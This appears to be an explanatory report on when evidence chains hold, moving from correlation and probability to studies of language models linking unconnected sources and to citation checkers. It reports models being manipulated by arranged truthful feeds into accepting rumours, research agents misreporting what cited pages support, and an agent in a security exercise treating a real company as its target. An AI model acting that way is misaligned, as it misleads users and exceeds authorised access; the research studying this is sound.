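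Moore (2006), in *Paradoxes in Film Ratings*, found a counterexample in a random sample of 100 films from Leonard Maltin's film guide. Newer films tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.509), and longer films tended to have higher ratings (0.318). But newer films did not tend to have higher ratings. That correlation was −0.148, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. When Moore separated the films by length, it became clearly negative, at −0.520 for films under 90 minutes and −0.280 for the rest. Newer films tended to have lower ratings than older films of similar length, but their greater length hid much of the difference.

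Mathematics sets limits on the third correlation. If a is the correlation between X and Y, and b is the correlation between Y and Z, then the correlation between X and Z lies between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If two correlations are both 0.6, the product ab is 0.36 and the square root is 0.64, so the third correlation can be anything from −0.28 to 1. If both are 0.8, the product is 0.64 and the square root is 0.36, so the third must be at least 0.28. Moore's two correlations allow a third anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.98.

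The online essay *When is correlation transitive* derives the limits by splitting X and Z each into a part that follows Y and a remainder uncorrelated with Y. The parts that follow Y contribute ab to the correlation between X and Z. The remainders can have any correlation with each other from −1 to 1, and it can't be determined from Y. At those two extremes, they subtract or add the full square root. The correlation between X and Z is certain to be positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1, so two equal correlations must each exceed about 0.71, which few correlations in the social sciences do.

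The same essay shows that if the two correlations are the only information available, and every arrangement of the remainders is equally likely, the third should on average equal the product ab. Two positive correlations are therefore weak evidence for a third. Two correlations of 0.3, which are respectable in a field with noisy data, give an expected third of only 0.09. Knowing what causes the correlations can make the estimate much better. Paulos describes a study of New York Yankees batting records in which players with many triples tended to have many hits, and players with many hits tended to have many home runs. Yet players with many triples tended to have fewer home runs. Anyone who knows baseball could have guessed that the product would be a bad estimate here, because triples tend to come from fast, slim players and home runs from big, slow ones.

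### When evidence passes through a middle step

Many conclusions are about single events, where there is no correlation to calculate. Philosophers then ask whether one statement makes another more probable. A statement x supports a statement y if the probability of y given that x is true, written Pr(y | x), is greater than the probability of y, written Pr(y).

This kind of support isn't transitive either. Roche (2012), in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, illustrates this with a card drawn from an ordinary pack. If the card is a heart, it is certainly red, so "heart" supports "red". If it is red, the chance that it is a diamond rises from 1/4 to 1/2, so "red" supports "diamond". But a heart can't be a diamond. Similarly, when a company announces a new finance director, that is evidence that the old one has left, and a finance director's departure is evidence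 that the post is vacant. But the announcement is evidence that the post has been filled.

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji found a condition that prevents this and published it in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003). If x supports y and y supports z, then x also supports z as long as

Pr(z | x and y) = Pr(z | y) and Pr(z | x and not y) = Pr(z | not y).

In words, once you know whether y is true, learning x tells you nothing more about z. Philosophers say that y "screens off" x from z. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021) note in *Screening off generalized* that Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober proved the corresponding result for probabilistic causes in 1983.

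The heart fails this condition because learning that the card is a heart rules out a diamond, even if you already know the card is red. The film example fails in much the same way, since a film's year still helps predict its rating after you know its length. A reliable witness who reports only that the card is red meets the condition, because the report tells you nothing more about the suit if you already know the colour.

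Under the condition, Shogenji's proof reduces to a short formula for how much x raises the probability of z:

Pr(z | x) − Pr(z) = (Pr(z | y) − Pr(z | not y)) × (Pr(y | x) − Pr(y)).

The first bracket is positive when y supports z, and the second is positive when x supports y, so their product is positive. Suppose the witness's report makes it 90 percent probable that the card is red. Half of red cards are hearts and no black cards are, so the formula gives (0.5 − 0) × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2. The report raises the probability of a heart from 25 to 45 percent.

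Shogenji argued that the condition usually holds when x is a report and y is what it reports. This means that a document reporting a fact normally supports whatever the fact itself supports. The exceptions are reports that carry information beyond the fact they report. Shogenji's example is the Dalai Lama stating, in Hindi, that he lives in India. Living in India makes it more likely that he speaks Hindi, but the language of the statement is much better evidence.

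In that example, x supports z more strongly than the route through y would suggest, so it seems odd for the condition to exclude it. Roche proved that the equals signs can be replaced with "greater than or equal to". The evidence x may then add support for z beyond what y provides, as long as it never takes any away. If your daughter tells you the neighbour has bought a Ferrari, you can conclude that he or she has probably bought a sports car. Even if your daughter has the make wrong, a car she mistook for a Ferrari is likely to be a sports car. Roche's condition covers this case, unlike Shogenji's. Neither condition is necessary, so a chain that fails both may still hold, but it needs its own argument.

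A conclusion can have support and still be improbable. In *Transitivity and intransitivity in evidential support*, Roche describes a result by the philosopher Igor Douven that, even when y screens off x from z, each link can raise a probability above 50 percent while the conclusion stays at or below 50. Suppose x raises the probability of y from 20 to 60 percent, and z has a 60 percent chance if y is true and a 10 percent chance otherwise. Then x doubles the probability of z from 20 to 40 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), but z is still more likely false than true.

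### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson combined findings from two sets of medical articles to suggest a new treatment. People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks, usually brought on by cold, in which the blood vessels in their fingers narrow and let little or no blood through. Articles on the syndrome described patients with unusually viscous blood and platelets, the cells that help blood clot, that clumped together easily. Articles on dietary fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, which nobody had proposed in print.

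The facts Swanson combined didn't establish that fish oil would help. Viscous blood might have been a result of the disease or a harmless accompaniment to it. In either case, thinning the blood would not have prevented attacks. Fish oil might also have had other effects that made the disease worse. Swanson therefore presented the connection as a hypothesis, which doctors could test.

Researchers at Albany Medical College tested fish oil in 32 patients and published the full results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned the patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or an olive oil placebo, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was taking which. The researchers then cooled the patients' hands in water baths and timed how long it took for blood flow in a finger to stop. In the fish-oil group, the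 median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another disease. The researchers were able to trigger attacks in some of these patients at the start. At the six- or twelve-week visit, they could no longer do so in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's resulted from another disease, such as scleroderma, did not benefit. Swanson's conclusion about "Raynaud's patients" therefore held for only one of the two groups the term covers.

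In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) counted the trial as support for the broader claim that sets of articles with no contact between them can contain undiscovered knowledge. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and its main results only just reached statistical significance. A single success also can't show how often such connections turn out to be right. To find that out, somebody would have to make many predictions the same way and count the failures too.

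### Comparing treatments that no trial has compared

Doctors often need to choose between two drugs that researchers have tested only against a placebo. *Indirect comparison* uses the placebo as a bridge to compare the two drugs from their separate trials, and statisticians have studied its errors in detail.

The following numbers are invented. In each trial, 600 patients took the drug and 600 took the placebo.

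| Trial | Patients | Relapses on placebo | Relapses on the drug | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Severely ill | 240 (40%) | 150 (25%) | 0.50 |
| Drug B | Mildly ill | 120 (20%) | 100 (17%) | 0.80 |

The odds of a relapse are the number of patients who relapsed divided by the number who didn't. For drug A they are 150/450, and for its placebo group 240/360. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.50, so the drug halved the odds.

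Drug B's patients were less ill to begin with, so directly comparing the relapse rates of the two drug groups, 17 percent on drug B and 25 percent on drug A, can't establish which drug is better. In *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis*, Bucher, Guyatt and colleagues (1997) warned that pooling drug groups from different trials in this way is no better than comparing patients who were never in a randomised trial. The conference abstract *Indirect comparisons* reports that 26 of 237 reviews that pooled randomised trials contained indirect comparisons, and that some of these 26 just added up the results of the treatment groups.

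Bucher and colleagues first compare each drug with the placebo group from its own trial, which keeps the benefit of randomisation, and then compare the results:

odds ratio of A against B = 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625.

Drug A now looks better, with odds of relapse more than a third lower than on drug B. This estimate is less certain than either trial's estimate because it contains the random error of both. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 0.92.

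The division is valid only if each drug's odds ratio would have been about the same in the other drug's trial. Statisticians call this the transitivity assumption. It is doubtful in this example because Drug A may work especially well in severe illness and have an odds ratio of only 0.80 in mild cases. If so, the two drugs would be equally good for mildly ill patients. Severity would then be an effect modifier, a characteristic that changes how well a treatment works. The placebos must also be comparable, since an injection of salt water may affect patients differently from a sugar pill. Dias, Welton and colleagues (2011), in *Inconsistency in Networks of Evidence Based on Randomised Controlled Trials*, attribute conflicts between direct and indirect evidence to effect modifiers.

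Bucher and colleagues tried their method on two drug treatments that prevent a form of pneumonia in people with HIV and that trials had also compared directly. The indirect comparison favoured one treatment, with an odds ratio of 0.37. The direct trials favoured the same treatment by much less, with a risk ratio of 0.64. The two measures aren't quite the same, and the difference between the results could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). Someone with only the indirect comparison would have picked the right treatment but probably overestimated its advantage.

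*Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2011) examined how often the two kinds of comparison disagree. It covered 112 cases, with 1,552 trials and 478,775 patients, in which some randomised trials had compared two treatments with each other and separate trials had compared each with a common third option. The direct and indirect results differed significantly in 16 of the 112 cases (14 percent), although chance alone should have produced about 5 percent. An earlier study had found 3 such differences in 44 comparisons.

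Direct and indirect results disagreed more often when there were few trials. Song and colleagues found disagreement in 31 percent of cases with three to five trials and in none of the 34 cases with at least 15. Disagreement was also more common for outcomes that depended on someone's judgment (28 percent) than for objective outcomes (10 percent). In one comparison of two gels for the skin disease rosacea, the direct and indirect results were both statistically significant but favoured different gels.

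The 14 percent figure could be too low or too high. Many of the cases had too few patients to reveal a real difference, so results with no significant disagreement may still have differed. Most of the original reviewers also had not made the indirect comparison. If they avoided it because the results looked inconsistent, Song and colleagues' sample contains more disagreements than reviewers would normally meet.

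An indirect comparison also needs more data. With the same total number of patients, a direct comparison is four times as precise. Splitting the patients between two trials doubles each trial's variance (a measure of random error), and combining the trials adds the two variances. This helps explain why only 13 of the 39 significant direct results had a significant indirect result in the same direction.

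An indirect result that disagrees with the direct one may still be right, because the direct trials may be biased or may have included different kinds of patients. Among the 65 cases in which one treatment was newer or more intensive, indirect comparisons did not systematically favour either treatment. Song and colleagues recommend checking whether direct and indirect results agree before combining them, and being cautious about firm conclusions when there is no direct evidence.

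## How often do models assert links their sources do not establish, and why?

In the most direct test so far, twelve of fourteen language models accepted rumours more than 65 percent of the time, although the posts they were given didn't establish them. The researchers designed the test to mislead the models, so it doesn't show how often models invent links in ordinary use. Models also make many unsupported statements when tested on ordinary research questions, but those tests don't separate invented links from other errors.

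### True posts and unsupported conclusions

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,090 rumours that had spread on Twitter during six news events in 2014 and 2015, including the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, the siege of a café in Sydney and the crash of a Germanwings airliner. For each rumour, they gave the models a short feed of truthful posts arranged to mislead them. No post presented the rumour as an established fact.

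Before showing a model the rumour being tested, the researchers had it report what it concluded from the feed, with its reasons and confidence. They then showed it the rumour and asked whether the feed supported it. They did this five times for each rumour and counted how often the model accepted it. The acceptance rate averaged 74.4 percent for the eight proprietary models and 70.3 percent for the six open-weight models, which anyone can download. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters, a measure of model size.

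| Model family | Share of runs in which the model accepted the rumour |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | mini 83.1%, full version 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | nano 85.5%, mini 72.7%, full version 65.9% |
| Claude Haiku | version 3 91.5%, version 3.5 76.7%, version 4.5 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B 55.4%, 7B 67.1%, 14B 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, small versions | 1.5B 71.6%, 7B 79.2%, 14B 76.8% |

Larger GPT models accepted fewer rumours than smaller ones, but larger Qwen models accepted more. Claude Haiku improved with each version, but the latest one tested still accepted 42 percent of the rumours. All fourteen models are small or date from 2024 or 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

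The rumours were false or unverified, and a few may have been true, but the question was whether the feed established them. Some acceptances may have been reasonable, because in a smaller set of 158 rumours, a checker found that a single post established the rumour in about 6 percent of the feeds.

In the *Charlie Hebdo* case, the posts placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, near the beginning of the attack and later reported his death. In all five runs, a model accepted the rumour that he was the first victim. But the posts gave no order of deaths, so the model had inferred that he died first from his early appearance in the story. In the Sydney case, a count of 13 people appeared next to reports about hostages, and in three of five runs a model accepted that there were 13 hostages. That error resembles the one about the two Kellers, because the people counted and the people held hostage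 needn't be the same group.

In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, at least half of the runs began with the model expressing at least 80 percent confidence in its first conclusion and ended with it accepting the rumour. That first conclusion wasn't always the rumour.

Combining several runs or adding a judge model helped little. When Hu and colleagues counted a rumour as accepted only if at least three of the five runs accepted it, acceptance was still between 60 and 75 percent, depending on the group of models. All five runs had read the same feed, so their agreement added no evidence. The researchers also gave the feed and all five reports to a judge model, the 14B version of DeepSeek-R1, which accepted between 58 and 70 percent. The same model had accepted 77 percent of the rumours as a reader, so a stronger judge might have caught more. Telling two small models to reason step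 by step raised their acceptance of the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours by 3 and 7 percentage points.

These rates are closer to a worst case than to an average for ordinary use. Acceptance of the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours was 27 percent instead of 77 when the feeds were prepared in a simpler way, and even those feeds were meant to mislead. The study gives no acceptance rate for feeds that nobody had arranged. But a search engine can put suggestive passages side by side without anyone intending to deceive, as may have happened in the Munich case. People who intend to deceive can also post in public, and checking whether each post is true wouldn't stop them.

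### Ruling out simpler explanations

Because the events were famous, Hu and colleagues tested whether three small models would accept 158 rumours without seeing any posts. The models accepted at most 6 percent when told to judge the evidence, and at most 20 percent when told to use their general knowledge. With the posts, they accepted between 57 and 89 percent. Replacing the real names in the posts with fictional ones changed these figures by about one percentage point at most, so the models were evidently responding to the posts.

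In another experiment, six open-weight models read 223 feeds that had already misled a different model. The researchers measured how strongly each post, on its own, moved a model towards accepting the rumour. Removing the strongest post from the feed reversed the verdict in 15.5 percent of the feeds, compared with 4.8 percent for another post chosen at random. The models had originally accepted the rumour in about 60 percent of the feeds, so they still accepted it in roughly three quarters of those cases without the most influential post. Inserting that post into ordinary reports about the same event didn't consistently make the models more willing to accept the rumour, because its effect depended on the posts around it.

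A useful model also has to accept conclusions that do follow from several sources. To test this, Hu and colleagues made up small worlds in which they knew every relation, such as which event came first or which place lay inside another. A conclusion was valid if a chain of stated relations led from one thing to the other. Three small models accepted 96 to 100 percent of the valid conclusions, including those requiring several steps. These scores alone don't show that the models can recognise valid conclusions, because a model that accepted everything would score 100 percent. One of the three, Llama-3.1-8B, had also accepted 89 percent of the news rumours.

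Differences in how strongly individual posts affected a model didn't separate valid conclusions from invalid ones. The researchers measured how much the posts in a feed differed in their effect, and set a threshold that 10 percent of feeds made of short, plain facts exceeded. Between 73 and 100 percent of the misleading feeds exceeded it, but so did 81 to 100 percent of the feeds that properly supported their conclusion. A post can sway a model because it is good evidence or because it prompts a guess. An alarm based on influence would therefore reject sound conclusions along with invented ones, so the researchers built a monitor that directly checks whether the posts support the conclusion.

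### Errors in research reports and summaries

Research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with links, provide evidence from more ordinary use. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in such a system on 130 research questions. They fetched each linked page and had a checker judge whether it supported the sentence citing it.

For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the sentence citing it in only 39 percent of cases for GPT-5 Mini, 48 percent for GPT-5.4 and 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them. For OSS-120B, an open-weight model, the figure was 24 percent. A reader who clicks a link and sees a relevant page may reasonably assume that it supports the sentence, but for several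 of these models it does not in more than half of cases.

Letting models search more made their citations less likely to be supported. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches or page visits) from 2 to 150. The share of supported citations fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop occurred by the tenth call. Nearly all the links still led to relevant pages.

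These failures include more than invented links. The checker compared each sentence with one page at a time, so if a report cited both A and C for the resignation claim, the claim would fail twice, since neither source alone supports it. The checker also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no citation of their own, even if the model meant it for only the last one. Other failures are simple mistakes about what a page contains.

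The same problem affects the result on searching more. A model that has read more pages may write more sentences that combine them, and the checker would count even the valid ones as failures. Onweller and colleagues suggest instead that models spread their attention over too many passages and mix up facts from different sources. They varied the number of tool calls to test whether too much information causes such errors, but the results fit both explanations. Still, valid combinations are unlikely to account for all of the drop to 17 percent, because it is so large.

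A reported hallucination rate can be misleading because it may include errors that are not fabrications. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) had five models of the time summarise what two to ten documents contained on a given topic. They reported that up to 45 percent of the content in summaries of news articles was hallucinated, and up to 75 percent in summaries of conversations. But they counted a point as hallucinated if it matched nothing on a prepared list of correct points about the topic. When they checked more than 700 points by hand, they found that most errors were too general or off the topic. In the news summaries, fabrications made up at most 9 percent of any model's errors.

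When the models had to report only what the documents had in common, 59 to 67 percent of their errors were points that the documents didn't share. Presenting these points as shared wrongly suggests that one source confirms another. The models also had trouble declining to answer. When asked about a topic that none of the documents discussed, GPT-4o still wrote a summary about 44 percent of the time.

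### Filling gaps in a story

*A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* (2026) describes summaries that keep the right names but change or invent the relations between them. It attributes these errors to language models predicting text from its context without separately representing who did what to whom. This may explain why such errors are possible, but it doesn't explain why a model makes them in some cases and avoids them in others, because the model writes every sentence the same way.

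A more specific explanation is that models fill gaps to make a coherent story. People do this constantly, and the claim about Keller's motive is the kind of story that results. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Lying with Truths* that several earlier studies found language models confidently claiming that one thing caused another when the two were only correlated or one merely followed the other.

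The rumour experiments fit this explanation. In the two examples from Paris and Sydney, the models added the detail that would complete the story. How the feeds told the story also affected the models' answers more than the names did. For 158 of the rumours, Hu and colleagues used the same method to prepare a second set of feeds from material with fictional names, then restored the real names. Three models accepted 35 to 65 percent of the rumours with these feeds, compared with 57 to 89 percent with the original feeds.

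The two sets may have differed in which facts they included as well as in how well the story held together, so this comparison doesn't isolate coherence. A better test would keep the facts fixed and change only how smoothly the text connects them. Until someone runs that test, gap-filling plausibly describes many errors, but the evidence that it causes them is indirect.

### Sentences without their subject

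Many search systems split documents into small pieces, sometimes single sentences, because they can match a short piece to a question more precisely than a long one. But taken out of its article, "He won the Academy Award for Best Actor" could be about Daniel Day-Lewis or Tom Hanks, and "The company sends invoices for services nobody ordered" could be about any company the user asked about.

Lee and Lim (2026), in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation*, used questions that require facts from several passages to test the effect of splitting. They took 200 questions from each of three standard collections and gave GPT-4o-mini the same passages in three forms. They always included the passages that contained the answer, so a failed search couldn't affect the result. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the model's wording matches the correct answer.

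| Form of the evidence | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passages | 49.2 | 65.1 | 64.7 |
| Separate sentences | 46.2 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Separate sentences, each with the name of its passage's subject | 47.9 | 64.6 | 65.2 |

Splitting lowered the scores by 2.2 to 2.9 points, and adding the name recovered most or all of the loss. Because only the form of the evidence changed, this is good evidence that missing subjects cause errors. The effect is small, though, and the scores don't distinguish between attributing a fact to the wrong person and overlooking it.

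The remedy takes little work, because a model has to identify each passage's subject only once, in advance. In another test, where the system had to find the evidence itself, adding the subject's name raised the scores of separate sentences by 3.0 to 9.5 points. Adding the name can't resolve every pronoun, because a passage about one person may contain sentences about someone else.

### Values that are easy to guess

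Models sometimes supply a missing fact because a likely answer is easy to generate. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models about made-up people, companies and places, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. The correct response was to admit not knowing. When asked which country "Tedoso Hall" is in, one model answered the United States.

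The researchers expected such answers for relations that have a simple form inside the model. A model represents each name as a long list of numbers. For some relations, one formula comes close to turning the numbers for the subject, s, into the numbers for the answer, o:

o ≈ Ws + b,

where the table of numbers W and the list b are the same for every subject. The country of a landmark fits this pattern well, while the chief executive of a company fits it poorly. If a relation fits, the model may be able to produce a plausible answer without knowing anything about the particular subject.

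The better a relation fitted the formula, the more often the models invented an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The models had instructions to answer with a single short phrase, which may have discouraged refusals in general. A simpler explanation for the differences between relations is that countries are easier to guess than chief executives because there are fewer of them. Lu and colleagues found that the concentration of likely answers did not account for the whole correlation, but they couldn't fully separate the two explanations.

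This is the weakest evidence for a cause of invented links between sources, because the study is correlational, most of the models were small, and none had any documents to consult. But it does suggest a possible cause to investigate. A model joining two documents may need a fact that neither contains, such as a company's home country, and may be most likely to supply it when a typical value is available.

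### Names that several people share

The most clearly documented errors come from shared names. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) compared three systems for answering questions from 167,050 filings by American companies. All three used the same model, and each answered 20 questions three times, for a total of 180 attempts. Six attempts ended in a confident false statement, and in all six the system had merged different people with the same surname. When asked about Monica Lozano, for example, it listed companies that belonged in the records of Mariano and Santiago Lozano.

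All six errors came from a system that turned each question into a database query and searched by name. Another system, which first matched the person to the permanent number that the US securities regulator assigns to every filer, made no such errors. The two systems differed in other ways, but Amin traced each of the six errors to its source, so there is little doubt that the shared surnames caused them.

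Amin's test does not show how common such errors are in practice. Amin wrote all 20 questions, tested a single model, and chose most of the people in the questions because they shared a surname with someone else in the records.

The third system searched for similar passages, as most assistants do, and made no confident false statements by Amin's count. It declined to answer in 39 of 60 attempts. When asked about supply-chain risks at the drug maker Moderna, it retrieved passages about such risks at NVIDIA, Entegris and other companies, because the search did not favour passages from the right company. The scoring checked for expected names, keywords and filing numbers, so it could have missed an answer that attributed another company's risks to Moderna without citing a filing.

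A partial name match can mislead a model. Hu and colleagues cite a case, reported by Anthropic in September 2026, involving a Claude agent in a cybersecurity exercise. The agent concluded that a real company was part of the exercise because its name resembled the fictional target's and its systems were accessible from the exercise network. Neither fact showed that the company had agreed to take part.

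Better information can also make false answers more common. When Amin gave the models a fuller description of how the database stored company names, the system that searched by name began to answer questions it had previously declined, and it made false statements more often. For four of the five questions that linked a person to several companies, it gave at least one false answer and at least one that wasn't false, so someone who asked each question only once could easily have missed the problem.

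## Can a checker recognise a conclusion that needs several sources?

A checker can recognise a conclusion that needs several sources only if it reads those sources together. Many evaluations give it one source at a time, so a correct conclusion fails the check however good the checker is. Giving the checker all the sources at once solves this problem, but it can then repeat the mistake it should catch, such as treating the two Kellers as one person.

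### From textual entailment to MiniCheck

Small checkers usually estimate the probability that a text supports a statement, and the developer chooses how high it must be for the statement to pass. Large language models can also check statements by following written instructions, without special training.

The task is older than today's language models. In 2005 Ido Dagan and other computer scientists organised a competition in recognising textual entailment. They defined a text as entailing a hypothesis if a reader would typically infer from the text that the hypothesis is most likely true. Readers can draw on everyday knowledge, so an article about a man's funeral entails that he has died.

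Early test collections mostly paired one short text with one hypothesis. In 2017 Alice Lai, Yonatan Bisk and Julia Hockenmaier built a collection that paired each hypothesis with four captions, written by different people for the same photograph. If one caption mentions a man on a ladder and another mentions a man painting a house, a reader can reasonably infer that a man on a ladder is painting a house. If the captions came from two photographs, nothing would connect the two men. Search results may not describe the same scene, so this kind of test measures whether a checker can combine facts, but not whether it can verify that the facts are connected.

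*MiniCheck* (2024) trained small checkers to combine facts, using realistic but difficult examples of factual errors that GPT-4 wrote. The checkers learned to check each fact in a claim and to recognise support spread over several sentences. For instance, one sentence of a document might report that Marlow's finance director resigned, and another that Orrin owns Marlow. A claim about a resignation in the Orrin group then needs both sentences for support. The best of the small models had 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of existing tests, at one four-hundredth of the cost.

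Within a single document, the same name nearly always refers to the same person. A checker trained on single documents could therefore become good at combining sentences without learning to check whether two mentions of "J. Keller" refer to the same person.

### How accurate are current checkers?

Ding and colleagues compared 15 detection methods on VeriGray, their collection of labelled summary sentences. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported sentences a checker accepts and the share of unsupported sentences it rejects. Random guessing scores 50 percent.

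| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Share of unsupported sentences it caught | Share of its alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 60.8% | 25.7% | 55.4% |
| Lynx 70B | 66.1% | 38.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5 with retrieval | 83.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% |

MiniCheck 7B, a larger model from the same family, missed about three quarters of the unsupported sentences. Both it and Lynx are specialised checkers. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, general models that worked from written definitions, did much better. But being large and general wasn't enough, since DeepSeek-V3 reached only 60.4 percent.

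GPT-5's lead may be slightly overstated, because it was one of five models used to review the labels. Before finalising them, the annotators rechecked every sentence on which any of the five disagreed with them. All the checkers date from 2025 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 probably make fewer errors.

Balanced accuracy also leaves out sentences that depend on outside knowledge, such as the summary sentence that turned green jackets into Masters victories. When Ding and colleagues had the general models sort sentences into all the classes, the models recognised few of these and mostly labelled them as supported. The researchers suggest that the models supplied the missing fact from memory without detecting that it was absent from the source. A checker that does this is unreliable for judging conclusions that combine sources, because the fact it supplies may be the one that connects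 them.

Retrieval gave GPT-5 access to web pages about the missing facts. GPT-5 was then right more often when it labelled a sentence as dependent on outside knowledge, but it didn't find more of these sentences. The material it searched was unusually good because the annotators had already collected the relevant pages.

A cautious developer could accept only sentences that the checker labels explicitly supported, meaning that the document contains an equivalent of everything in them, and have people review the rest. With GPT-5 and retrieval, this policy accepted more than 60 percent of all sentences, and fewer than 4 percent of those accepted were unfaithful. But no source contains an equivalent of the resignation claim ("A finance director in the Orrin group resigned in March 2024"), so people would have to review it and every other valid inference of that kind.

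VeriGray's summaries each had one source document. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025, revised 2026), Mishra, Sharma and colleagues studied answers based on several retrieved documents. Three language models voted on whether the documents supported each claim, and the result matched 90 percent of 1,029 human judgments. Cohen's kappa was 0.78, the same as between two human reviewers.

Agreement was slightly higher, at 91 percent, for questions where the documents supplied different pieces of the answer. But many of those claims may have had full support from a single document, so the figure doesn't show how reliably the models recognise support that comes from several documents together.

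### One source at a time or all together

Suppose an answer makes the resignation claim and links to Source A, which reports that Marlow's finance director resigned, and Source C, which reports that Orrin owns Marlow. An evaluator can check the claim against each source separately or against both together.

Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, check each source separately. Their method is for research agents, whose reports may contain more than a hundred pairs of a claim and a cited source. A judge model gives a pair 1 if the source fully supports the claim, 0 if it supports part of it and −1 if it doesn't support it. For a report with m pairs, they calculate

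average support = (sum of the m scores) / m

strong support rate = (number of pairs that score 1) / m.

The resignation claim gets 0 for A and 0 for C, because each source supports only part of it. The fine claim ("Marlow's former director was fined"), with links to A and B, also gets two zeros, because A shows only that Marlow had a finance director who left, and B only that somebody called J. Keller was fined. The method would give the valid inference and the invented link the same score even with a better judge model.

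Fan and colleagues applied the method to 100 reports from each of four commercial systems. The strong support rate was 71 percent for OpenAI's system, 69 percent for Qwen's, 56 percent for Perplexity's and 55 percent for Gemini's. Some of the missing support must reflect real errors, but valid combinations of sources also lower the score, as they did in the test by Onweller and colleagues.

The judge's average support scores differed from those of three human experts by 0.29 on a scale two points wide. The researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions to match these experts on the same 120 reports, so the agreement is partly due to the tuning. The agreement also can't show that the rule is good, because the experts followed guidelines the researchers had set.

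*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) had already introduced a benchmark, ALCE, that joins the cited passages. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), which uses ALCE's measures as training rewards, writes them out as formulas. Let s be a sentence and C the set of passages it cites. Let σ(text, s) be 1 if a checker finds that the text entails the sentence, and 0 if not. Citation recall is then

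recall(s) = σ(all of C joined, s).

Citation precision concerns a single citation c. It counts as precise if

σ(all of C joined, s) = 1, and either σ(c, s) = 1 or σ(C without c, s) = 0.

The cited passages must together support the sentence, and the citation must either support it alone or pass the leave-one-out test, meaning that the other passages no longer support the sentence when the citation is removed.

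If the answer cites A and C for the resignation claim, recall and precision are both 1, because the joined text supports the claim and removing either source leaves it unsupported. If the answer also cites B, recall stays at 1 but precision falls to two out of three, because the claim doesn't need B. If it cites only A, recall is correctly 0.

The scores for the fine claim depend on the checker. A careful checker finds that A and B together don't show that the two Kellers are the same, so recall is 0 and neither citation is precise. A careless one assumes that they are the same and finds that the joined text supports the claim. Removing either source then breaks the apparent support, so both citations count as precise and the invented link gets a perfect score. The leave-one-out test can show which sources a conclusion depends on, but not whether it follows from them.

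The precision measure also rejects some useful citations. In an example from *ALiiCE* (2024), one citation supports an entire sentence and a second supports only one of the sentence's two facts. ALCE counts the second as redundant, although a reader might welcome the confirmation.

Duplicate sources cause a worse result because they distort the leave-one-out test. If the answer cites A, C and a trade magazine that repeats C's report about the ownership, only A counts as precise. The ALCE paper also acknowledges that its entailment model can't detect partial support, so the model's precision scores are lower than human evaluators'.

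### Rules written for joint evidence

Mishra and colleagues address joint support directly in CATS, their method for scoring answers. For each claim, the judge models first list the documents that support it alone. Only if there are none do they consider whether two documents together support it. Let S be the set of documents that support the claim individually, P the pair that supports it jointly, if there is one, and C the documents that the answer cites. The claim passes if

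C ∩ S ≠ ∅ or C ∩ P ≠ ∅,

which means that the answer must cite at least one document from S or from P.

The resignation claim passes under this rule, but it would also pass if the answer cited only A. The judges would know that C supplies the missing fact, but the reader would have no link to it. The rule also allows at most two documents, so a warning that depends on a patient's medication list, a laboratory report and a drug leaflet would fail even if the answer cited all three.

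Mishra and colleagues also tell the judges to lean towards inclusion when in doubt, and to accept a document that supports a claim's core even if details are missing. A judge could decide that the core of the resignation claim is that a finance director resigned in March 2024. Document A would then be enough on its own, and nobody would check the ownership, so an answer that named the wrong parent company could also pass.

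Under the instructions, a document about a different person doesn't count as support. This safeguard is useful for the fine claim, but a judge can apply it only after noticing that B may be about a different person. The voting rule requires a document or pair to get the votes of the most heavily weighted judge and at least one other, which guards against one model's mistake but not against a mistake the models share.

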